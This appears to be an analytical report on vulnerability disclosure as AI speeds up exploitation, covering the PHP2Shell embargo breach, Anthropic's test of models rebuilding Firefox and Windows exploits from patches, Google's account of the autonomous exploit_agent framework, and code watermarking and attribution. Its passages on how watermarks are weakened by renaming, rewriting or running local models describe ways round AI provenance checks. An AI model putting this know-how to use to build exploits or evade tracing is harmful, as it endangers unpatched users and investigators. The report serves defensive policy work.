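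### PHP2Shell and the broken embargo

In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP failed a day or two before it was due to end. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

PHP's developers first saw signs of one flaw in 2024, after an outside audit. They knew of no practical way to exploit it, and every possible fix risked breaking other software, so the work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, called the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

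On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. This clear case of rediscovery favours short disclosure deadlines.

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after the first report. Two shorter deadlines would have expired before then: Anthropic's 30-day limit on 10 September and Project Zero's future 60-day limit on 10 October. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust a deadline for an exceptionally complex fix and might have done so here, but Project Zero has removed most of its exceptions.

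The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the software that people install. In an interview, Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the PHP Foundation, explained that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others therefore needed the patch in advance so that their users could update at once (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). He said firewall companies such as Cloudflare also needed time to write rules that would protect sites whose owners were slow to update. The embargo eventually included close to 100 vendors, according to a PHP Foundation board member.

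The embargo held for about ten weeks. The chief executive of Chainguard, a software company, says one of the researchers told the company on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that it found the flaw that same night by giving an AI model a basic prompt. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on 17 October. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the people behind that attempt had heard a leak or found the flaw themselves.

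Rumours then spread on social media, and on 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies went round and sped up other people's efforts to write an exploit, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. A forum user who was unaware of the restrictions also broke the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

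The PHP developers moved the release a day earlier, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. They couldn't release it sooner because distributors were still packaging the fix. Chainguard published its own fixed versions at 07:41 that morning, more than six hours before the scheduled release.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons: the bug had been easy to find and exploit, much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board replied that nobody had confirmed a working exploit and that the reports described people probing. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sided with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would have no effect.

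Barnes seems right about this case. Chainguard's early release protected the people who installed its versions that morning, but it let attackers study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for one. The benefit lasted only a little over six hours. Lorenc's first reason is harder to dismiss. If a basic prompt was enough for Chainguard, it was probably enough for others, so the ten weeks of secrecy protected users less than the PHP team could have known.

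According to Arghire, the PHP security team had found no working exploit at the time of the release, but attempts became widespread shortly afterwards. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Some of the exploits people boasted about online were fake. Dusch checked several and found that they worked only against a modified copy of PHP.

Many servers will stay vulnerable. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer supports. The PHP team helped others adapt the fix for some old versions, but the security company Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. For the owners of those unpatched systems, the timing of publication makes little difference beyond the first few weeks.

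The PHP team took the opposite approach with a related but much less serious flaw. On 23 October it published a warning and a setting that administrators could change, and left the fix for a routine release. The flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026). *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project patched another seven critical flaws on 19 November. One of those patches completed October's repair, which had left part of the problem in place where anyone who studied the repair closely enough could find it.

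## How quickly others can rebuild a withheld exploit

Keeping an exploit secret protects people only while nobody else can write code that uses the same flaw to the same effect. Even if Anthropic secures its own copy perfectly, that doesn't stop others from writing an equivalent without seeing the original.

An outsider can rebuild a withheld exploit in two ways. The first is independent discovery, in which they find the same flaw by examining the software themselves. This can happen at any time, even before the software's maker knows the flaw exists. The second is to work backwards from a published fix. This is only possible once the fix is out, but it is usually much easier because the change to the code shows where the flaw was.

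A hint can also make independent discovery easier. Chainguard says it knew only that something was coming in PHP, and it found the flaw the same night.

Until a flaw is fixed, it stays secret for as long as it is hard to find. Once the software's maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, and the maker can't prevent this without also withholding the fix from users.

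### Anthropic's test on published fixes

Building an exploit by working backwards from a fix used to take scarce experts a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks. The paper also counts the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry, which is a poor example because WannaCry's makers used a leaked exploit and didn't have to rebuild one.

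On 8 June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of how much faster AI models could rebuild exploits. They gave the models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs web pages' code, and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. All the Windows flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have been trained on reports of them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that this was true of the flaws in the test as a whole.

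Firefox is open source, so for each flaw the model received the code change, the severity rating, and a copy of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not get the original bug report or the test Mozilla's developers wrote to check the fix. Windows is harder because it is closed source. For each Windows flaw, the model received the program files from before and after the patch, a rough machine-made reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public advisory. In both cases it worked without internet access and had three attempts at each flaw.

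For Firefox, a proof of concept counted if it crashed the old version but not the fixed one. To count as an exploit, the code also had to read a secret from a file the engine is supposed to block access to. On Windows, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic re-ran the Windows submissions on fresh machines, where another AI model checked for cheating.

| | Firefox (18 fixes) | Windows kernel (21 fixes) |
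|---|---|---|
| Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the fastest | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to the slowest | Roughly three hours | Within six hours |
| Exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Proofs of concept, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview took roughly 12 hours to produce its eight Firefox exploits. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, which anyone could pay to use, got close to a Windows exploit several times but never finished one. Anthropic ran its public models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would have found it harder to get even the two Firefox exploits that Opus 4.8 produced.

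Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, and for seven of them it produced a proof of concept every time. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one flaw. Someone with access to Mythos Preview and the public fix would hardly need a stolen proof of concept for those seven flaws.

These times are short compared with how long fixes take to reach users. For the Firefox flaws, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release that contained it. In one case, Mythos Preview took just under an hour to build an exploit from a fix that users could not install for another 18 days. Firefox gets fixes to users faster than most software does, because it downloads updates automatically and Mozilla now issues small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer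 a patch to 90% of the Windows devices it manages, and it forces a restart on day 11.

Microsoft's advisories had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for one that had the lowest rating. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which machines to patch last may therefore be choosing the wrong ones.

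### What the test leaves out

The results cover only two narrow kinds of flaw. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run code on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attack also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

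The reported times are also best cases, because each is the fastest of three attempts. Each flaw was timed separately, so an attacker would have to work on every patch at once to get all 18 Windows proofs of concept within six hours. The times exclude about two hours spent preparing the Windows files.

Anthropic concludes that a lone operator with a few thousand dollars and "no specialized expertise" could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The dollar figure is well supported, but the claim about expertise is less so, because Anthropic's specialists chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the machines on which the model tested its code. A beginner would have to do all that or get a tool that did it.

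Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox fixes and 13 of the 21 Windows fixes, although it had usually managed to trigger the flaw. Turning a crash into control of the machine was the harder step, and a withheld exploit already contains that work.

### exploit_agent

By November, someone had built a tool of this kind for real attacks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a framework called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed.

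*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch and, when it found a likely flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. Google says this is the first time attackers have turned patches into exploits without human involvement. In its previous quarterly report, in September, Google had found no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

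The framework used several leading commercial models as well as models running on the operator's own hardware. A commercial developer could close the operator's account, but the local models would still work.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google has not said how many organisations the framework broke into. The server held data stolen from victims, and traces on it suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. But *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) notes that Google named no victims and did not confirm that every target had been compromised. It adds that the framework had been analysing an add-on for the website software WordPress, but that this doesn't prove the framework found a usable flaw there.

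Another reason for caution about the stolen data is that the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and installing back doors on websites, so some or all of the data may have come from these older methods. The public accounts establish that someone built an automated system for turning patches into attacks and aimed it at real targets, but they give much less evidence of how well it worked.

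The operator's identity is uncertain too. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, points to a Russian comment in the framework's settings that told whoever installed it where to put the access keys. Google names no group or country, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. The comment may not have been written by the operator, since people reuse each other's files. The Chinese-speaking operator who ran DarkSword in the summer, for example, was still using files with Russian comments.

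Some of the AI-written exploits that Google saw did not work, and the tools left plenty of traces for defenders. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Google thinks patched flaws suit language models particularly well because the material to read is limited, whereas a search for a new flaw could go on indefinitely.

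In late August, attackers were already using two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers, when the flaws became public. Riley reports that within a day, security researchers had used language models to write their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, tracked the start of a new campaign. It hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the attackers took control of the whole network within minutes. The attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models, but nobody has published proof. Withholding the full details for 30 days after a patch, as under Anthropic's current policy, would not have slowed the campaign, which began nearly four weeks before that period would have ended.

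### Dirty Frag

People can also work out an exploit from a fix before the maker has announced anything. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that Theori's researchers found with AI assistance, had drawn attention to a class of similar flaws. One of these was Dirty Frag, which the people handling it had agreed to keep secret until 12 May 2026. On 7 May, an outsider who didn't know about the embargo published an exploit after reading a public change to the code.

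Nobody had broken a promise, but the developers had published the fix while they were still keeping the explanation secret, and the fix was enough for others to rebuild the exploit.

Open-source projects are often in this position. They could keep the fix private until the last day, as the PHP team tried in October, but then they have to trust everyone who gets an early copy. A project could reduce both risks by releasing the fix soon after writing it, which would also make a long embargo unnecessary.

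Copy Fail probably made the early exploit more likely. Once a flaw is famous, more people watch for changes that look like fixes for similar flaws. So publishing one exploit can make it harder to keep others secret, even when they target different flaws.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Before AI models could do this work, researchers tried to measure how often separate people found the same vulnerability. Their answers differed a lot.

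In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software, and found that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

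The gap between these estimates matters for anyone setting a disclosure deadline. At an annual rate of 5.7%, outsiders would find about 1.4% of the flaws in any 90 days, if discoveries were spread evenly over the year. Based on the Android figure, someone else would find one in five within 90 days.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. The owners of a private stockpile keep the flaws that look hard to find. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so they would have missed a rival who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people reported to software makers, and many of those people were searching the same popular products at the same time.

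Both estimates describe human researchers of a decade ago. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for AI models, although Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery. The PHP case, with three separate reports in two weeks, is consistent with that. But people remember such coincidences, and calculating a rate would also require counting the flaws that only one team found.

The rate is probably higher now, because thousands of people can point the same model at the same code, and two copies of one model are likely to find the same things. Mythos Preview's perfect record on seven Firefox flaws is some evidence of this. However, it had the fixes to guide it, and an unaided search would surely be less consistent.

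Evidence from Project Glasswing suggests that others are slow to rebuild withheld exploits, since attackers seem not to have found most of what Mythos Preview was finding. But this evidence covers only the project's first few months, when few outsiders had a comparable model.

The maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports know which of the flaws someone else had already reported. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the number of these duplicates, with dates, so that others could calculate the rate and see whether it is rising.

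### When withholding still buys time

Withholding is most useful for a flaw that has no fix and is hard to find, because attackers have no patch to study and outsiders would have to discover the flaw independently. This protection weakens each time a better model becomes available to everyone, so keeping a flaw secret for a year is much riskier than keeping it secret for a month.

Long exploit chains are also harder to rebuild. Mythos Preview turned eight of the 18 Firefox fixes (44%) into exploits. If an outsider had the same chance of rebuilding each part of a four-flaw chain, such as the browser exploit that Anthropic described in April, and the parts were independent, the chance of rebuilding all four would be 0.44⁴, or about 4%. This is only an illustration, and it understates the attacker's chances, because the attacker could replace a missing part with a different flaw that does the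 same job. Someone who stole the finished chain would not need to rebuild any of it.

Some exploits also contain a technique that would help exploit other flaws, such as a new way past one of a phone's defences. The most advanced exploits in Coruna used non-public techniques like this. A patch shows outsiders which mistake the maker corrected, but it may not show how the exploit got past other defences. The technique can therefore remain useful long after the original flaw is fixed, which is a good reason to keep the exploit withheld even when every user has the patch.

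Withholding an exploit helps least when it targets a single flaw in open-source software whose fix is already public. Anyone with a model as capable as Mythos Preview may be able to rebuild the exploit in hours, and open-weight models are close to that level. Rebuilding it still takes some effort and perhaps a couple of thousand dollars. Withholding it is more effective against people who would run a finished exploit but wouldn't set up a model to write one, at least until someone sells them a tool like exploit_agent.

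Those few extra weeks help only people who can update in that time. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance schedules, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. Many of their owners will still be waiting for the fix when the finder publishes the details.

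## Watermarking generated code

If an investigator recovers an exploit from an attacked phone, a watermark in the code could help show where it came from. The AI developer adds the watermark while the model writes the code, or just before the user receives it.

### Counting favoured tokens

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In code, a token might be a bracket, a keyword or part of a variable's name. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the basic way to hide a pattern in these picks:

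1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token to start a random-number generator.
2. The generator marks a share γ of the vocabulary as favoured. The favoured list changes from step to step.
3. The software raises the scores of the favoured tokens slightly, and then picks the next token as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds each list and counts how many of the file's tokens were favoured.

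The lean towards favoured tokens matters only where more than one token is plausible. At one strength that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, it multiplies a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and the key favours one of them, that token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If an unfavoured token starts with a probability of 99.9%, its probability stays at or above 99.3%. This protects the quality of the writing, but leaves almost no watermark in highly predictable tokens.

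Someone who writes without the key will still hit favoured tokens by chance, at a rate of about γ. The detector therefore measures the surplus:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens scored and G is the number that were favoured. The numerator is how far G exceeds the count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The detector reports a watermark if z is above a threshold, often 4. It needs the key but not the model, so it runs quickly and takes little compute.

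Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages of news-style prose at that threshold. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words.

### A long file and a short one

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a detector scores a file of 200 tokens, of which 130 were favoured. An unmarked file would have about 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Roughly 11 in a million unmarked files would score that high.

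A shorter file might have 60 tokens, 42 of them favoured. Chance would give 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.9, so z is about 3.1. Nearly 1,000 in a million unmarked files would score at least that high. The shorter file is therefore much weaker evidence of a watermark than the longer one, even though its share of favoured tokens is higher (70% against 65%).

Both rates come from the bell curve, which only approximates the true distribution. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) showed that for 200 tokens and γ = 0.5 the approximation makes false alarms look rarer than they are. An exact calculation gives about 13 false alarms per million for the long file and 1,300 per million for the short one. Repetition can cause more false alarms, because the detector scores a pair of tokens the same way each time it appears. Kirchenbauer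 and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. That is sensible, but code is repetitive, so it leaves fewer tokens to score.

The effect of a false-alarm rate depends on how many files someone checks. If a security company scans a million 60-token files, 1,000 of them marked, and flags everything that scores 3.1 or more, about half of its flags will be wrong even if it catches every marked file. With 200-token files and a threshold of 4.2, it would get about 11 false alarms. For a single file from a single attack, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand may be low enough to justify further investigation, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a customer.

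Many exploits are short. The 732-byte Copy Fail script is perhaps 200 to 250 tokens long, and in many of those positions only one token would work. If 65% of the scored tokens are favoured, a detector needs about 180 of them to reach a score of 4. If only 55% are favoured, because the model had fewer choices, it needs 1,600.

### Why code is harder to mark than prose

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a one-line loop that sums a list of numbers. The first few characters almost determine the rest, so a person and a model would write much the same line. Forcing a different token is risky because, as *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) points out, one misplaced token can stop a program from compiling or change what it does. An exploit may leave even less room for such changes than ordinary code, because it often depends on exact values.

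Some published detection rates for code partly measure the prose around it. Models tend to explain their programs in comments and in a paragraph afterwards, and this text is easier to mark. *Code Acrostic* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a token-selection scheme meant to put more of the mark in the code itself. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, the scheme detected 85% of marked outputs when the detector scored everything, but 35% when it scored only the code. The rate for SWEET, an older scheme that marks only the positions where the model has plenty of choice, fell from 87% to 16%. The code-only rates are more relevant to exploits, because an exploit on a victim's phone is unlikely to include the model's explanation.

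Programmers also routinely use tools to tidy the spacing and line breaks in code, and they rename variables to suit the rest of a project. Readers seldom alter prose in comparable ways. These changes alter the tokens, so a detector that rebuilds the favoured lists from the tokens it sees may give wrong results.

Biasing the model's token choices more strongly makes the watermark easier to detect but can break more programs. Three teams have measured SWEET's effect on HumanEval, with different results. Lin and colleagues found that the model solved slightly more problems with the watermark than without it. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a loss of 2.4 percentage points, and *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a loss of 13 points. The teams used different models and settings, so any claim that a watermark is harmless needs to specify the model and settings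 tested.

### Three ways to mark a program

*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) uses token selection, the approach described so far, to hide an eight-bit message that could identify a user or a model version. It interferes less with the choice of keywords and operators, where a changed token is most likely to break the code. It also ties the message to an estimate of what the code does, so that renaming a variable disturbs the message less.

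Structural rewriting stores a message in finished code by using equivalent ways of writing the same step. For example, a program can build a list in a long loop or in a single line, and each such choice can store part of the message. MATRIX stores its message twice, once in these choices and once in small changes to variable names, so one copy is still readable if edits damage the other.

Trained-encoder methods train one neural network to choose harmless rewrites that encode a message and another to read the message back. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its networks on 25,000 Python functions and on versions that a language model had rewritten.

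The three papers measure success differently. SynMark reports the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly, and MATRIX reports the share of marked programs that it detects. RoCoMark's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing would score 50% on SynMark's and RoCoMark's measures.

| | Xu and colleagues (SynMark) | Nie and colleagues (MATRIX) | Zhang and colleagues (RoCoMark) |
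|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | HumanEval, three code models | Python programs by two models, three benchmarks | Four Python benchmarks |
| Detection before edits | 80–89% of bits | 99.2% of programs | AUROC of 97% on one benchmark |
| Effect on function | 2 to 8 points fewer problems solved | At most 0.14 points fewer | Over 99.7% of working programs still work |
| After renaming variables | 78–84% of bits | 96–99% of programs | AUROC of about 90% with half renamed |
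| After machine rewriting | Not tested | 51–54% of programs | AUROC of 74%, average of five models |

If errors fall independently, reading 80% to 89% of SynMark's bits correctly means recovering the whole eight-bit message only about 17% to 38% of the time. Limited restructuring of the code, milder than a full rewrite, cut the share of correct bits from 80% to 64% on one model. The loss of function shown in the table is also larger in relative terms, because the unmarked models solved only 22% to 40% of the problems. SynMark still did much better than the older schemes in the same test, one of which reduced a model's success rate from 22% to 2%.

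MATRIX has the best detection rate, but it also flagged about 3% of the unmarked programs on one benchmark. At that rate, a million unmarked files would produce about 30,000 false alarms. Requiring both copies of the message to match removed those false alarms, but it also means that one copy can no longer serve as a backup when edits damage the other.

RoCoMark's message has only four bits, so an unmarked program has about a one-in-16 chance of matching a given message. In a test with one rewriting model, the detector caught 46% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the unmarked ones. Longer messages would help, but a short program may not have room for them. Nie and colleagues tried a seven-bit code, which still carried a four-bit message plus error correction, and it fitted into 361 of 760 programs.

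Other designs improve on some of these numbers but have drawbacks. *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do the structural rewriting. It recovered about 98% to nearly 100% of the bits in four programming languages, and 77% to 83% after machine rewriting. However, its detector has to find the original, unmarked code and compare it with the suspect file. An AI developer would therefore have to keep a library of every exploit its model had written, and accept the risks of storing them. The developer could also trace a file without a watermark by searching that library directly for similar code.

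Javidnia and colleagues trained a small model to write marked code by itself, rewarding it both for programs that passed their tests and for a mark the detector could recognise. The method avoids damaging the code, as the marked model solved 58% of HumanEval at the first try, compared with 55% before this training. But the signal is fairly weak on some benchmarks. The AUROC was 73% on HumanEval and ranged from 71% to 91% across four benchmarks, and machine rewriting lowered it by another 2% to 9%.

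Across these studies, marks usually survive light editing, and rewriting by another language model weakens them much more.

### No test on real exploits

No published results show how any of these six schemes performs on exploits. The benchmarks consist mostly of short programming exercises, though CLASP was also tested on functions from open-source projects. These benchmarks include tests that show whether a watermarked program still works. Checking an exploit would require running it against a vulnerable machine, and nobody seems to have measured how often a watermark would make one fail.

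The closest work is *MCGMark* (2024), a watermarking scheme for tracing malicious code. *MCGMark* collects 129 real examples of malicious code written by language models and examines about 22,000 malicious GitHub repositories. The scheme marks all of a model's code without deciding what is malicious, because an attacker can reuse harmless code in a harmful program. This design also suits exploits, since a legitimate tester and a criminal can use the same file. The paper states that a watermark can't prevent malicious code or make it harmless.

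Compiled programs are another gap, because the detectors in these papers work on source code. Compiling turns source code into instructions for the processor. It removes comments and layout, usually drops variable names, and may rearrange the rest. Javidnia and colleagues leave compiled programs and whole repositories to future work. Watermarks for compiled software exist, some decades old, but the software's maker adds them when building the program, a step the AI developer doesn't control.

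This gap matters less for exploits that stay in source form, as DarkSword and Copy Fail did, because a detector would at least have source code to analyze.

### Claude's own watermark

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of Google's method, SynthID-Text. Like the basic scheme, SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to influence which token comes next.

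According to United Nations University, Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, both in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in the interface that other companies' software uses. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 among the marked models. So an exploit that an approved user generates today probably carries some trace of the mark. It is unknown how much of the mark a detector could read in a short exploit. Anthropic also warns that the mark may be unreliable under some settings on several older models.

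In September 2026, an outside researcher, Desyatirikov (2026), tested whether someone without the key could tell that Claude's text was watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov ran a published test in ten configurations on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked, and the test never found a watermark. Desyatirikov then showed on an open model that the test can miss an active watermark, depending on a small detail in how the software applies it.

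A redesigned test found an unusual pattern in Fable 5.1's word choices and none in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unwatermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions. This broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict under the test plan was "inconclusive". Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them then showed a pattern of the same size. This is decent evidence for a real watermark, though an unwatermarked open model also showed a shift that large.

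The test used simple word choices, such as names of fruit, so it provides no evidence about code. It does suggest that an investigator can't check a suspected exploit for Claude's mark without Anthropic's help. Desyatirikov did not have access to Anthropic's detection service, and the company hasn't disclosed the watermark's settings. A private key makes the mark harder to forge, but a court or a rival company would have to trust Anthropic's report of a match or find an independent examiner whom Anthropic trusted with the key.

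### The EU's marking duty

Anthropic introduced its mark to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article covers providers of systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. The output must carry a machine-readable mark and be detectable as artificial.

The article doesn't mention source code, and its wording alone doesn't settle whether the duty to mark text covers it. Code is text in the ordinary sense, but a provider could argue that lawmakers were thinking of articles, messages and other writing meant for people to read. The Act also requires marks to be reliable only as far as this is technically feasible, taking account of the type of content. Even if the duty covers code, a provider could reasonably say that a 60-token script can't carry a reliable mark.

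The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, so that transition has just ended. Providers don't have to mark older output. The exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in April therefore fall outside the rule, and any that still exist may well be unmarked.

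### Cobalt Strike's customer number

The nearest real case is human-written software. Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool now sold by the US company Fortra, to imitate an attacker on a client's network. Its main component, Beacon, runs on the machines the team has broken into, and each copy contains a number derived from the customer's licence.

Security researchers call this number a watermark, although anyone who extracts Beacon's settings can read it without a key. Fortra can match a genuine number to a customer, which gives customers a good reason not to misuse the tool or let a copy leak.

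Criminals have used Cobalt Strike for years, and its watermark number has helped defenders study them. Incident reports often list the number next to the addresses of the attackers' servers. If an uncommon number turns up in two break-ins, an investigator has a reason to look for other links between them. The number can also connect a new server to ones that researchers already know about.

Cracked copies made the number much less useful for identifying a culprit. Some carry a zero, and others carry whatever number came with the cracked release, so unrelated groups share it. One common value, 305419896, is 12345678 in hexadecimal and is evidently a placeholder. A match with a cracked copy's number mostly shows which pirated version someone used, and Fortra and its partners have had to pursue the unauthorised copies by other means.

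A statistical watermark is harder to erase than a single number like Cobalt Strike's, because it runs through the whole file. But it probably shares one weakness with Cobalt Strike's mark, which was most reliable for customers who had bought the product honestly, the people least likely to commit crimes with it.

### What a match would tell an investigator

If Anthropic found a strong watermark match in an exploit recovered from an attack, that would be good evidence that a Claude model wrote much of the file. It wouldn't show who carried out the attack, because someone may have stolen the code from the person who requested it. The basic scheme doesn't identify the requester either, so Anthropic would have to search its records. By default, those go back only 30 days for Mythos models, and a kit like Coruna can stay in use for much longer.

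A message in the watermark could identify the account if it had enough bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 users, but an organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier may have 75. Distinguishing that many takes seven bits, and identifying the organisation or correcting errors would take more.

If the detector finds nothing, the investigator learns very little. A person or an unwatermarked model may have written the exploit, or the file may be too short for detection or have been edited. Criminals can choose an unwatermarked model, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines control the software that picks its tokens, so they can turn off a watermark applied at that step. A developer could train the watermark into the weights, as Javidnia and colleagues did, but this would help only with models whose developers chose to do it.

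A watermark does not stop an exploit from running. It might deter an approved user who expects an investigation, though there is no evidence yet of how often it would.

Watermarks may be most useful against people who copy an exploit without changing it. Censys tracked an operator who did this with DarkSword's leaked payload. A readable watermark in that payload would have stayed readable after the leak.

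Organisations that hold exploits could also use structural marks, whether a person or a model wrote the code. A company could give each recipient a slightly different version of the same file and record who got which. A separate mark for each partner might have helped Microsoft trace the proof of concept that leaked in 2012. Nie and colleagues simulated a similar scheme with three organisations, and their detector matched marked programs to the right organisation 92% to 100% of the time. Their programs were benchmark exercises, and a company would have to test every marked copy of an exploit before sending it out.

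## Tracing an exploit to its maker, its model and its user

An investigator who recovers an exploit from a hacked phone may want to know who wrote it, which AI model helped, who leaked or sold it, or who is using it now. People call all four questions attribution, but each can have a different answer. At least three groups used the Coruna exploit kit, for example, and probably none of them wrote its exploits. Identifying the group behind the fake finance pages doesn't show who built the kit or how the group got it.

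The evidence for each answer is in different hands, and some of it disappears quickly:

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs in a provider's logs | The AI developer | 30 days by default for Anthropic's Mythos models | Which model helped, and through which account |
| Reused code and internal names | Anyone with a copy of the file | As long as someone keeps a copy | Who wrote it |
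| Comments and their language | Anyone with a readable copy | Until someone removes or rewrites them | Who wrote or edited a particular part |
| Delivery servers and domain records | Hosting companies, registrars, security firms | Servers may vanish in weeks, but archived records can last years | Who is using it now |
| Payments, contracts and staff access records | Employers, payment services, prosecutors, courts | Often years | Who leaked or sold it |

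### Searching a provider's logs

An AI developer that has kept a model's outputs can search them for the recovered code. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, but finding edited copies requires a search for similar code. A match would show which account received the code and when, but not whether the account's owner used the exploit, sold it or had it stolen.

Thirty days is short for this purpose, but a developer could keep hashes of generated code for years without storing the exploits. Those hashes would match only unchanged files, but attackers sometimes reuse files unchanged, as Censys found when it compared copies of DarkSword.

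In the cases Google has made public, it started from the user's account rather than a recovered file. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test proofs of concept. It could see the prompts because Gemini is its own model. In its report, Google does not connect them to an exploit found on a victim's machine.

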